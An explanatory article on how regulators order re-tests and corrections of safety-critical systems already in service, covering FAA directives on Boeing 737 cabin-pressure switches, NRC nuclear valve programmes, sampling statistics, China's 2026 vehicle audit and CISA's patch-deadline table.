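# Regulator-ordered re-testing and correction of safety-critical systems already in service

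## Latent defects and the orders that deal with them

Regulators sometimes have to order new tests and repairs on equipment they approved years earlier. In September 2020, for example, an airline reported that on three of its Boeing 737s, both switches that trigger the cabin-pressure warning had failed a test. The fault had not shown up in ordinary flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with an order covering every 737. That order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021), uses the word "latent" for a failure that neither the crew nor the mechanics get any sign of.

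A latent defect is a fault in a system in service that normal operation does not reveal. Whether a defect is latent does not depend on its severity. A squealing brake may be more dangerous than a dead warning switch, but its defect is not latent because the driver can hear it. Warning and backup devices are especially prone to latent defects because they are inactive in normal operation whether or not they work, so only a test can show their condition. Regulators therefore order re-tests, which are tests of systems already approved and in service, when someone has found or suspects a defect.

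The fleet is all units in service that share the design, part or software version in question. It can include several makers' models, because makers buy parts from common suppliers. Under its code of practice, *Vehicle safety defects and recalls*, Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) traces a faulty component to its supplier to find out whether the fault occurs elsewhere. If that proves impossible, it alerts every maker that might have fitted the part. A correction is the repair, replacement, software change or permanent limit that removes the defect or makes its risk acceptable. The definition includes permanent limits because some defects are never repaired. For example, permanently banning an airplane from flying into icing conditions counts as a correction, even if the wing is unchanged.

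Someone must work out how far a fault extends before anyone can write a sensible order. If a garage refitted one car's brake hose badly, only that car has the fault, and the garage can correct it. If a supplier hardened one month's bolts wrongly, the order can cover only the serial numbers from that month. Most of the work is tracing those bolts, and replacing them with good ones of the same design fixes the problem. A design fault is harder to deal with because it affects every unit, including those not yet built, and a new copy of the same part would have the same fault. An engineer must devise a design change, and the factory must adopt it. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, American rules give both jobs to the holder of the type certificate, the company that owns the FAA's approval of the design.

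Investigators often cannot tell at first how many units a fault affects. DVSA expects a maker's investigation to establish whether the root cause is maintenance, a later modification, or the original design or manufacture, and its code allows for makers who later discover that they identified the affected group incorrectly. The FAA ordered tests on every 737 before it knew why the switches were failing. It is probably better to risk wasting some tests by covering the whole design, because an order limited to one batch leaves defective units in use if the fault turns out to be in the design.

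### Why approval before use misses some defects

Approval shows only how a product behaves under the conditions someone thought to test. British product safety law presumes that a vehicle with type approval, the official certification of a design before sale, is safe unless evidence shows otherwise. DVSA gives power steering as an example of where this presumption can mislead. Because testers measure the steering effort with the assistance off, a car whose assistance fails on the road counts as safe until compelling evidence, such as accident data, contradicts the approval. But the test presumably reveals little about how a driver copes when the steering becomes heavy partway through a bend.

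Approval also relies on failure rates that nobody has yet observed in service. A warning system might have two switches, each assumed to have a one in 1,000 chance of failing before the next test. If the failures are independent, the chance that both switches will have failed by then is one in a million. But if the true figure for each switch is one in 50, the chance for the pair is one in 2,500, so underestimating the individual risk by a factor of 20 underestimates the combined risk by a factor of 400. Independence is also doubtful, because switches of the same make, age and maintenance history tend to fail for the same reasons. Boeing at first decided that the 737 switch failures were not a safety issue, partly because of an expected failure rate that later analysis showed was far too low.

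Other defects develop after approval. Steam generator tubes in a nuclear plant, which separate the radioactive reactor water from the steam that drives the turbine, degrade over years of heat and corrosion. After tube inspections at the Maine Yankee plant produced findings significant to safety, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote to other plants asking them to act. It also reminded them to use techniques and equipment that could reliably detect the kinds of degradation their tubes might suffer. The reminder matters because a clean inspection record may mean only that the old probe could not detect the damage.

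Finally, people may start to use the product differently. DVSA does not normally treat the failure of an electronic driver-assistance system as a safety defect, since the system only helps with what the driver should already be doing. But DVSA acknowledges in its code that driver behaviour changes over time and that this judgement may have to change with it. If enough drivers come to rely on automatic braking, its failure without warning becomes dangerous even though the car has not changed. Of the reasons approval misses problems, this seems the hardest to test for in advance, because drivers come to rely on the product only after it has worked well for a while.

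### From the first finding to the last unit

The regulators of different industries use different vocabularies, but their responses contain much the same steps:

1. Finding: a test, an accident or a run of complaints turns up the defect in a few units.
2. Inference to the fleet: engineers and the regulator decide whether the other units are likely to have it.
3. Priority tier: the regulator places the defect in a class whose members share the same urgency and usually the same deadline.
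4. Correction deadline: the regulator sets the date, or the amount of use (flight hours, for example), by which the correction must be in place.
5. Interim restriction: a limit on use applies until someone has made the correction.
6. Correction: the maker or the operator repairs, replaces, reprograms or permanently limits each unit.
7. Check: somebody tests whether the correction removed the defect and whether it introduced another.
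8. Completion: the maker or the regulator counts the units done. The completion rate is the share of affected units that have received the correction.

Few cases go through the list in order. British manufacturers must tell DVSA about a confirmed defect even if they don't yet have a fix, which gives the agency time to consider warning drivers. If the threat is immediate, the recall includes an instruction not to drive the vehicle, so the restriction comes well before any repair. The finding may also need revising. The FAA (2022) replaced its 737 order after the first round of tests showed that unclear instructions for setting up the test adapters could make good switches appear to fail.

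### The legal forms

What a regulator can do at each step depends on whom the law lets it command. The table compares the main American forms.

| Legal form | Who must act | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness directive (14 CFR part 39) | Whoever operates the aircraft; separate rules oblige the design's owner to devise the fix | The operator |
| Vehicle recall (49 U.S.C. 30118–30120) | The maker | The maker, with a cut-off for vehicles over 15 years old |
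| Nuclear generic letter | The plant's licensee must reply in writing; the actions themselves are requests | The licensee |
| Nuclear order (10 CFR 2.202) | The licensee, or another person whom the order names | The licensee, in the usual case |
| Binding operational directive (44 U.S.C. 3552–3553) | Federal civilian agencies, as operators of their networks | The agency |

Only the recall puts the main burden on the maker. There is a case for putting it on either the maker or the operator. The maker caused the defect, knows the design and can spread the cost, but it does not control the units it has sold. An operator can always stop using the system, and making continued use illegal gives the operator a strong reason to get the work done.

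An airworthiness directive is a legally binding rule requiring owners of an aircraft type to inspect it, change it or limit its use. Directives also cover engines, propellers and appliances. Under section 39.5 of *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), the FAA issues a directive when it finds that (a) a product has an unsafe condition and (b) the same condition is "likely to exist or develop" in others built to that design. Condition (b) excludes a defect confined to one badly repaired airplane, and the words "or develop" cover defects that are likely to appear with age. An internal FAA panel, the Corrective Action Review Board, evaluates the potential unsafe condition before the agency's engineers start work on a directive.

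Anyone who operates the product must then comply with the directive, and each flight without the required work is a separate violation. The directive still applies if the owner has modified the part concerned. Owners may propose another way of reaching an acceptable level of safety, or a different compliance time, but they need the FAA's approval before relying on it. Directives often incorporate a manufacturer's service document, which makes the manufacturer's advice legally binding, and where the two conflict the directive prevails. Compliance can cost little. For the 737 switches, the FAA estimated $85 of labour for each test and $1,363 where a switch needed replacing.

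The FAA has three types of directive, and the FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* sorts them by how quickly owners have to act:

- Proposed rule followed by a final rule. This is the standard route. The agency publishes the proposed remedy, takes comments from the public, and answers the substantive ones when it issues the final rule.
- Immediately adopted rule, officially a "final rule; request for comments". The agency skips the proposal when the danger cannot wait, for instance because owners must finish the work in less than 60 days. It invites comments afterwards and may amend the rule in response.
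- Emergency directive. The agency sends it straight to registered owners and operators, for whom it takes effect on issue, and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, later.

The first 737 directive took effect the day it was published in July 2021. But its replacement followed the standard route and took more than six months, from the proposal on July 7, 2022 to the effective date of January 26, 2023.

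In a recall, a maker must notify owners of a defect and remedy it, sometimes by remote software update. Under *49 USC 30118*, the Secretary of Transportation must notify the maker immediately after making an initial decision, based on testing, investigation or another source, that a vehicle has a safety defect. The U.S. Code's remedy provisions then require the maker to repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation, as the maker chooses. The remedy must be free unless the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the notice. A maker that has not adequately repaired a vehicle within 60 days of its presentation is presumed to have taken too long, and must replace it or give a refund unless it can rebut the presumption.

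However, all of this begins only when somebody presents the vehicle. The remedy provisions don't require private owners to do so, and an owner may drive a defective car for years after receiving the notice. Rental companies are an exception. They generally must stop renting out an unremedied car within 24 hours, or within 48 if the notice covers more than 5,000 of their vehicles. The shortfall is at least visible, because Congress requires the road safety regulator to publish completion rates every year.

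Nuclear regulation works in stages. The NRC sends a generic communication when an issue might raise safety concerns for several licensees or suppliers. This test is looser than the FAA's "likely", and the consequences are correspondingly milder. The NRC's *Generic Communications Program* distinguishes information notices, which pass on operating experience, from generic letters and bulletins, which request information or action and typically require a response. Bulletins are for urgent matters. The agency now issues generic letters less often, and the list in *Generic Letters* shows none between 2009 and 2014 and none from 2017 to 2022.

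The licence conditions require a licensee to submit statements under oath, on request, so that the Commission can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The Commission can then issue an order. The NRC inspector general's *Audit of NRC's Use of Orders* (2012) defines an order as a written directive to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, to stop a practice, or to take other proper action. The licensee normally has 20 days to answer an order under oath and may demand a hearing.

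Under the eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it. A licensee who objects must present evidence that the order rests on mere suspicion or error, but the NRC's staff still bears the burden of persuasion. The presiding officer may not suspend the order while considering the objection. If the order imposes a backfit, which is a change to a plant the NRC has already licensed, the NRC must also satisfy its separate backfit rules unless the licensee consents.

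The orders for government computer networks have the narrowest reach. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* describes a binding operational directive as a compulsory direction to an agency, meant to safeguard federal information from a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk. A directive can therefore come before any break-in. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) writes these directives, and its *Cybersecurity Directives* notes that they do not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. They also do not bind the companies that wrote the faulty software.

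Purchasing rules can partly make up for a directive's limited reach. CISA (2026) issued directive 26-04, which ranks security updates by risk. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for government use, then changed its own rules to match. Adoption of those rules becomes mandatory by December 7, 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026), so cloud suppliers that want government business face similar demands although the directive is not addressed to them.

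### Deployed AI models

The same questions arise for AI. A deployed model is an AI model that customers or the public are using, together with its safeguards and tools, such as the filters that stop a chatbot from helping with a dangerous request. Developers usually test a model before release, but a third-party evaluation, a test by another body, perhaps a government institute or a university group, may expose a failure they missed, such as a way of wording requests that gets past the filters. Most customers would never come across this failure in ordinary use, so it is a latent defect. It probably affects everyone using the same version with the same safeguards, so they form a fleet. It is much less settled who may then order a correction, by what date, and who checks the result, although the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission some powers of this kind. The division between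 maker and operator also shifts. A developer that runs the model on its own servers is both, and can change every customer's copy in a day, but if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

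## From one failed test to re-testing the whole fleet

A regulator usually learns of a latent defect from a few failed tests and must then judge whether thousands of units that nobody has tested recently have the same defect. This is hard because nobody can count hidden failures as they happen. A burst tyre is recorded the day it bursts, but a warning switch may have been dead for a week or for two years when a mechanic finds it. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) acknowledges in *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition* that the only data on such failures usually come from maintenance and crew checks, and it wants engineers to estimate the rates conservatively. If nobody can show that an aircraft system still meets its safety targets at the failure rates seen in service, the CAA assumes that the condition is unsafe.

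### How often a hidden failure is present

How much of the time a part is dead depends on how often it fails and how long each failure lasts before the next test. Suppose the part fails at a rate of λ per hour, and mechanics test it every T hours and replace it if it is dead. The probability that it has failed by t hours after a test is about λt, as long as λt is small. This probability rises in a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is λT/2. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours and is tested every 6,000 hours is therefore dead 3% of the time.

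Designers often fit a second part as a backup. If the two fail independently, the probability that both are dead at t hours is (λt)², and the average over the interval is (λT)²/3. With the numbers above, both parts are dead 0.12% of the time. Squaring the 3% would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because mechanics test both parts on the same day, so both are least reliable at the same time.

But identical parts often fail for the same reasons. Engineers can allow for this by assigning a fraction β of all failures to causes that disable both parts at once. The second part gives no protection against those failures, so they contribute βλT/2 to the fraction of time with no working part. The independent failures contribute ((1 − β)λT)²/3. The table shows results for β = 10%.

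| Share of time in the failed state | Test every 6,000 hours | Test every 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One part alone | 3% | 1% |
| Both parts, failures independent | 0.12% (1 in 833) | 0.013% (1 in 7,500) |
| Both parts, 10% of failures shared | 0.40% (1 in 250) | 0.11% (1 in 900) |

With tests every 2,000 hours, adding a second independent part would make a total loss of the function 75 times rarer. If 10% of failures share a cause, it would be only nine times rarer. Shared causes also reduce the benefit of more frequent testing. Cutting the interval to a third makes independent double failures nine times rarer, but double failures of all kinds only about 3.6 times rarer. The 10% is illustrative, and real values have to come from records of joint failures, such as those that *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Stockton, 2003) reviews for valves in American nuclear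 plants from 1980 to 2000.

A regulator facing unexplained failures can do little about λ or β, because reducing either requires some idea of the cause, but it can shorten T by issuing an order. This is probably why more frequent testing is a common first response. Choosing the right interval takes a further calculation, which belongs with correction deadlines.

### The 737 pressure switches

The cabin-pressure warning on a 737 depends on switches that sense the cabin altitude, the height at which the outside air would be as thin as the air in the cabin. The warning should sound once the cabin altitude passes 10,000 feet. Without it, the pilots may not realise they are short of oxygen until they can no longer fly the airplane. In 2012 the FAA ordered airlines to have two switches on every 737, so that one could fail without the crew losing the warning.

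In September 2020 an airline reported three airplanes with two dead switches each. All three were different models of 737, so a problem confined to one model was unlikely. How surprising the result was depends on how many airplanes the airline had tested. The imaginary part in the table, tested every 6,000 hours, has a 6% chance of being dead on the day of the test. If the switches matched that part and failed independently, both would be dead on 0.36% of airplanes, and an airline that tested 100 airplanes would find three or more double failures only about 0.6% of the time.

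The three airplanes were a good reason to collect more data, but they could not settle the failure rate, even though they look like strong evidence against the assumed one. The world had more than 9,000 of these airplanes, enough for about 93 fleets of 100. If all 93 fleets ran the test, the chance that at least one would get a result this bad by chance is about 40%, and that airline is the one that reports to the regulator. Shared causes of failure are another possible explanation. With a 10% shared-cause fraction, an airline with 100 airplanes would find three or more double failures about 6% of the time, even if the individual switches were as reliable as assumed.

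Boeing's first judgement, in November 2020, is easier to understand in this light but still hard to defend, because it relied partly on the failure rate that the tests had cast doubt on. Boeing reversed it in May 2021, eight months after the failed tests. The reversal followed further assessment of operators' data, according to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2021).

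With the cause still unknown, the FAA had no permanent fix to order in its directive of July 2021. The directive covered 2,502 airplanes on the US register, while AIN's *FAA Calls For Boeing 737 Cabin Pressure Switch Inspections* (2021) put the worldwide number at 9,315. Airlines had to carry out the first test by whichever of these points came last:

- 2,000 flight hours after the previous test of the switches;
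- the airplane's first 2,000 flight hours in total;
- 90 days after the directive took effect.

After that, they had to repeat the test at least every 2,000 flight hours. A full round of testing would cost American operators about $213,000.

Boeing had already recommended in June that airlines run these tests. The FAA made them compulsory and extended them to more aircraft. It added the old 737-200 because Boeing had not sent its message to operators of that model. It also covered the 737-100, although none were flying anywhere, in case somebody returned one to service in the United States.

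The FAA described the directive as an interim action, and much of its purpose was to collect data. If a switch failed the first test, the airline had 10 days to report it to Boeing. For a year, airlines also had to send Boeing monthly lists of the airplanes they had tested, which Boeing needed to calculate a failure rate. The FAA recommended, but did not require, that airlines return failed switches to the manufacturer. This seems an odd choice, since the cause of the failures was the main unknown.

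These reports revealed the false failures that led the FAA to replace the directive in December 2022. A mechanic who connected an adapter by the wrong side could jam the switch during the test. United Airlines argued that, with better instructions in place, airlines should eventually be able to return to the longer test interval in the standard maintenance programme. The FAA refused because, after it examined the first round of data and the trend since airlines adopted the better instructions, its risk analysis still showed that the old interval was unacceptable. Bad tests had exaggerated the problem but did not account for all of it. The FAA also refused American Airlines' request to use a test hose of any length, because an unnoticed kink in a long hose could make a good switch fail the test.

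### Nuclear valves that passed the wrong test

American nuclear plants had the reverse problem, because their routine tests passed motor-operated valves that could not do their job in an emergency. In these valves, an electric motor moves a disc into or out of the path of the water. Opening the valve takes little force when the pressure is the same on both sides, but far more when the pressure is much higher on one side, because it pushes the disc against its seat. Engineers call the difference in pressure between the two sides the differential pressure.

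At 1:35 a.m. on June 9, 1985, one of the two main pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio stopped, and the reactor shut down 30 seconds later. Two steam valves then closed when they should not have, which cut off the steam driving the other main pump. The auxiliary water supply should have taken over, but an operator closed its two supply valves by mistake, the motors could not reopen them, and both auxiliary pumps stopped because their turbines ran too fast. According to the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), the steam generators had essentially boiled dry before any water reached them. Workers opened the valves by hand and restarted the pumps, and there was no major damage or abnormal release of radioactivity. The NRC's investigators thought that effective maintenance, testing and study of earlier experience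 would probably have prevented many of the equipment failures.

The two valves had failed for the same reason, so having two gave no protection. A torque switch stops the motor if the resistance becomes too great, and a bypass switch disables the torque switch while the disc is leaving its seat, when the resistance is normally highest. The plant set the bypass on both valves using a procedure that did not allow for slack in the mechanism, and the intended setting was too short anyway. The torque switch therefore cut in too early on both valves and stopped the motor. When engineers repeated the conditions afterwards, the valves opened at low differential pressure but stuck at high differential pressure.

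The NRC's *Bulletin 85-03* (1985) listed earlier warnings, including a 1981 case at San Onofre in California, where valves in both halves of an emergency cooling system failed to open against pressure. The plant had tested those valves at every refuelling, but never with pressure across them. The agency also had early results from a survey of 36 valves at four sites, which found wrongly set bypass switches on 75% of them. If the 36 had been a random sample of all such valves, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 58% to 88%, but the real uncertainty was wider because valves at one site share the same procedures and technicians. The NRC cautioned that a wrong setting did not necessarily make a valve inoperable. Even so, the survey made it very hard to treat Davis-Besse as one plant's mistake.

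The bulletin of November 1985 covered valves in a few important systems, mainly those for high-pressure emergency cooling and emergency feedwater. Plants had to work out the greatest differential pressure each valve might face, correct the switches, and test the valve at that pressure where practicable. Operating plants had two years to finish, and they had to report the valves' condition before any adjustment. NRC staff extrapolated from these results to valves outside the programme and concluded that safety-related valves in general would fail under emergency conditions much more often than earlier estimates had suggested.

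The NRC did not act on this conclusion until June 28, 1989, when it issued Generic Letter 89-10, *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (1989). The delay was itself a problem because many plants were holding off until the letter came out, as Murley (1989) recorded a month earlier in the memo *Generic Letter on Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance*.

The letter extended the programme to every safety-related motor-operated valve, and to any other valve in a safety system that somebody could leave in the wrong position. It asked each plant to proceed in this order:

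1. Review the design basis of each valve, meaning the conditions, accidents included, in which it must work.
2. Calculate the correct switch settings for those conditions.
3. Change the settings where necessary, and test the valve at the design differential pressure or flow wherever practicable.
4. Write procedures to keep the settings correct for the life of the plant, because wear can make a once-correct setting wrong.

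Plants were to schedule the valves with the greatest effect on safety first. They had to reply within six months and finish within five years or three refuelling outages, whichever was later. The NRC estimated that the review, planning and paperwork would take each licensee about 2,000 hours, not including the work itself. It attached a list of 33 faults that plants had already found, including wrong switch settings, hardened grease and undersized motors.

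Tests under realistic conditions then exposed a problem that better switch settings alone could not solve. The NRC reported from its inspections that many valves needed more thrust than the industry's standard equation predicted. Some valves failed during the tests. Others worked, but analysis of the measurements showed that they might have failed in an accident. The programme had begun as a response to badly adjusted switches, but it also revealed weaknesses in the valves' original design and qualification. In *Information on Schedule and Grouping, and Staff Responses to Additional Public Questions* (1994), the NRC admitted that plants had found more problems than its staff had expected in 1989.

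The work also ran late. Under the 1989 letter, a licensee could revise its schedule without NRC approval if it notified the agency and kept a justification on site. By March 1994, three months before the earliest completion date, inspectors had found some plants well behind. The NRC responded that a plant might get more time for testing, but it expected every valve to have settings based on the best available data by the original date. A plant that wanted an extension now had to submit details of each untested valve, including its relative importance to risk, 60 days in advance. Nebraska Public Power District, which owned the Cooper plant, made its case for more time in *Request for Schedule Extension; Generic Letter 89-10 Activities* (1995). In September 1996, more than seven years after the letter and eleven after Davis-Besse, the agency described the industry as still "nearing completion".

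In a further generic letter, *Periodic Verification of Design-Basis Capability of Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valves* (1996), the NRC asked plants to keep checking these valves. Research had shown that the thrust a gate valve needs can rise with use before levelling off, while the motor's output can fall with age. A valve that passed in 1992 might therefore fail in 2002 even if nobody had touched it. The NRC accepted intervals of up to ten years, but a plant that wanted to go beyond five years or three refuelling outages first had to check the assumptions behind the longer interval against its early results. The NRC did not require plants to repeat the full-pressure tests, some of which had damaged valves. Most licensees joined a shared programme in which, according to Nuclear Engineering International, plants tested valves over five years to see whether friction was increasing.

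### When a sample is enough

Plants could not test every valve at full pressure, because the installed pipework often made it impracticable to reproduce accident conditions. In its 1994 guidance, the NRC therefore set out what it would look for if a plant grouped similar valves and tested only some of them under those conditions. The plant should test about 30% of the group, with a minimum of two valves, and where possible choose those that mattered most for safety and had the least margin. Every valve in the group should still have a diagnostic test without pressure. If one valve performed poorly, the plant should assess what this meant for each of the others.

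Statistics alone would not justify such a small sample. If a share p of a large fleet is defective, the probability that n units drawn at random all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest defective share that is still plausible after n passes, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Thirty passes with no failures therefore put the defective share below about 10% with 95% confidence, and 300 put it below about 1%. The approximation is inaccurate when a plant tests three valves from a group of ten, but counting the possible combinations gives an exact answer. Even if all three valves pass, the plant cannot rule out at 95% confidence that five of the other seven are defective.

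Engineering knowledge makes the smaller sample defensible. If the valves are alike, three tests measure the thrust that this kind of valve needs three times, and a comfortable margin in all three is good evidence about the rest. Choosing the weakest valves to test also helps. But the NRC's later findings weaken the argument somewhat, because the tests showed that apparently identical valves could need significantly different thrust. Plants that relied on grouping needed a generous margin to cover that variation.

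The 3/n rule also depends on the test being able to detect the defect. However many valves San Onofre tested without pressure, clean results would have put a limit only on the share that fail without pressure. One failure in 30 random tests is compatible with a defective share anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%, which is a reason to test more units before deciding how large the problem is.

Sampling cannot replace testing every unit if the defect appears in only some units. A sample estimates how common the defect is, but defective units outside the sample stay in service. If the FAA had ordered tests on 300 airplanes, it might have estimated the failure rate of the pressure switches well, but any failed switches on the other 2,202 would have stayed in service. If the fault is in the design, a few tests can be enough, and the maker can then correct the whole fleet without testing each unit first.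 Identical copies of software come close to this case. For an AI model, though, the sample size would be the number of test prompts, and rare failures could remain even if every test passed.

Testing everything also makes sense when failures are rare but have grave consequences. Under the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than one airplane in 1,000 has two dead switches takes 3,000 clean tests, more than the 2,502 Boeing 737s on the US register in 2021. The rule overstates the number needed when the sample is a large part of the fleet, but the exact figure is still about 1,580. At $85 a test, sampling is not worth the trouble just to spare the remaining third.

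### China's audit of every carmaker

The American orders each began with the failure of a particular part. On August 27, 2026, four Chinese government departments ordered a broader, year-long campaign covering all makers of road vehicles and the laboratories that test their vehicles. CCTV's *Four Departments Launch Special Campaign to Improve Production Conformity and Quality* (2026) lists the four areas of concern as reliability, durability, the testing of new technologies, and production conformity (whether vehicles leaving the factory match the approved design).

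There were many reasons for suspicion. Six days earlier, Tesla and eight Chinese electric vehicle makers had announced fixes for 4.3 million vehicles because of concerns about emergency door releases, the largest recall in the country's history. Caixin's *China Launches Yearlong Auto Safety Review Amid Intensifying EV Competition* (2026) links the campaign to aggressive cost-cutting and the rapid introduction of technology that makers had not tested enough. These pressures affect the whole industry, so a defect at one company is some evidence of problems at its competitors, even if they share no parts. The industry ministry had already told the leading carmakers to search for safety risks at a meeting reported in July by the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026).

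Carmakers must now inspect their own operations and those of their key suppliers, and report to local authorities by the end of 2026. According to Reuters (2026), they must promptly file a recall plan with the market regulator for any defect they find. The inspections also cover driver-assistance and autonomous-driving systems, and each company's ability to manage software updates, monitor incidents and respond to emergencies.

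A company that audits itself thoroughly may have to pay for a recall that a careless competitor avoids. The FAA limited this problem with the 737 by prescribing the test and the altitudes between which a switch had to respond, so airlines had little room to interpret the result. A similar pass mark is much harder to write for a driver-assistance system, which may handle one junction well and the next one badly. Local authorities will therefore have to judge how carefully each company searched as well as what it found, which will be hardest when a company reports no defects.

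## Sorting defects into priority tiers

A regulator that believes a defect affects a whole fleet must still decide how urgent it is relative to other pending repairs. The FAA can give an aircraft defect a numerical priority rating, which is practical when serious defects arrive a few at a time. Software flaws are too numerous for that. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive, put the number of publicly known flaws at more than 160,000. CISA therefore uses a lookup table, in which the combination of answers to a few yes-or-no questions about a flaw determines its correction deadline.

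### The table in directive 26-04

The current table comes from CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), which the agency issued to federal civilian agencies on June 10, 2026. It closely follows a method from Carnegie Mellon University, whose computer security centre defines each question in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*:

- Can an untrusted outsider reach the system over a public network such as the internet?
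- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have actually used?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Would a successful attack give total control of the software (or disclose everything on the system), or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every flaw with an official number. Each agency has to work out exposure itself, because exposure depends on how the agency has connected the system. The same flaw can therefore have different deadlines on two servers in one building.

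| Attack | Listed, exposed | Listed, not exposed | Not listed, exposed | Not listed, not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, total control | 3 days + check | 3 days + check | 3 days | 60 days |
| Automated, partial control | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Manual, total control | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| Manual, partial control | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next upgrade |

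"Next upgrade" means the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, and "check" means a search for signs of an earlier break-in. *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (IANS, 2026) points out that the deadlines run in calendar days, so a weekend can use up most of a three-day deadline.

According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, gave reporters a simpler rule that three or more dangerous answers mean a three-day deadline. That is correct, but the number of dangerous answers alone does not determine the longer deadlines. If the only dangerous answer is that the flaw is listed in the catalogue, the agency has 14 days to fix it. If the only one is exposure or automation, the agency has 60 days, and if it is total control, the agency can wait until the next upgrade. Evidence of real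 attacks therefore shortens the deadline more than the damage an attack could do.

Two hypothetical flaws show how this works. One is in the gateway staff use to log in from home. Anyone on the internet can reach the gateway, and an automated attack would give total control, but there is no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw. The agency has three days to correct it. The other flaw is in an archive that can be reached only from the internal network. An attack would also give total control, but the attacker would have to work by hand, so this flaw can wait for the next upgrade.

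If the agency can't update the gateway in three days because it needs to test the new software first, it can take the gateway off the public internet, which moves the flaw to the 60-day tier. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, notes that deadlines under the directive change with the facts, and that the directive recognises disconnection as a way to shift them. The flaw is still there after disconnection, but far fewer attackers can get at it. Staff also can't log in from home.

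If CISA added the gateway flaw to the catalogue, taking the system off the internet would no longer gain the agency any time. It would have three days either way, and would also have to check for a break-in. Under CERT/CC's matrix, a flaw with all four dangerous answers does not move to a slower tier once the system is off the internet, although Automox, which sells patching software, says it does. The stricter treatment makes sense, since an automated attack that gets into one machine may spread to others inside the network. If CISA listed the archive flaw too, its deadline would move up from the next upgrade to 14 days.

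### Checking for an earlier break-in

A patch, the software update that removes a flaw, keeps new attackers out but does not remove an attacker who got in last week and has since created an administrator account. This problem could be common. According to CISA's directive 22-01, of the flaws that attackers had ever used, 42% were in use on the day they became public, half within two days, and 75% within 28 days. At those rates, attacks on about half of these flaws would begin before even a three-day deadline expired.

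The directive calls the check "forensic triage". CISA's accompanying guidance recommends a timetable, which Inside Privacy summarises. The hours count from the moment CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue:

1. Within 2 hours, the agency decides whether the flaw requires the check. If so, it calls in a response team and sets up communications that don't depend on the suspect network.
2. Between 2 and 24 hours, the team copies evidence, starting with data in the computer's memory, and then installs the patch.
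3. Between 6 and 24 hours, it starts to contain the affected systems, taking care not to destroy evidence or alert the intruder too early.
4. Between 24 and 48 hours, it looks for unauthorised access, movement to other machines, and stolen data.
5. Between 48 and 72 hours, it reports what it found and recommends what to do next.

The team has to collect evidence before it patches because installing an update often restarts the computer, which wipes the memory. IANS found the directive vague about what the check must contain, and expects most agencies to search their logs for known traces of an attack. A clean result would then not rule out an attack that left none of those traces.

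The table requires agencies to check for an intruder in only three of its 16 cells, all for listed flaws that give total control. If a listed flaw is exposed and automatable but gives only partial control, the agency must correct it within three days but does not have to look for an intruder. This difference is hard to justify on timing, because attackers may have started exploiting both kinds of flaw equally early.

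### Why CISA replaced its older directives

CISA's 2019 directive, *BOD 19-02*, ranked flaws by a standard severity score. Agencies had 15 days to correct a "critical" flaw on an internet-facing system and 30 days to correct a "high" one, counted from when CISA first detected it. The score did not reflect whether anyone was using the flaw in attacks. Two years later, Directive 22-01 added a catalogue of flaws known to have been used in attacks, because attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws and often combined several with modest scores. Agencies normally had two weeks to correct a listed flaw, or six months if its official identifier dated from before 2021.

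Under the two directives, agencies had to urgently fix many flaws that nobody was exploiting, and most listed flaws had the same deadline regardless of which system they were on. Directive 26-04 revoked both on the grounds that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Comparing the code before and after a patch can show attackers where the flaw was. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security the week before, and Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the directive as one of the order's first results.

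AI also helps researchers and attackers find more flaws, so agencies have more to correct and less time to do it. They can't speed up every correction, so the table lets them postpone many. When CISA applied it to the flaws at one large agency, 1% fell into the three-day tier and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Results from one agency are weak evidence for more than a hundred agencies, and even 1% may be a lot of work. An agency with 200,000 uncorrected flaws across its machines would have 2,000 to correct in three days.

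The directive gave agencies until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. Butera said CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it thought agencies could meet a three-day deadline. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, doubts they can. In 2025, the median time for organisations to fully resolve a listed flaw was 43 days. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

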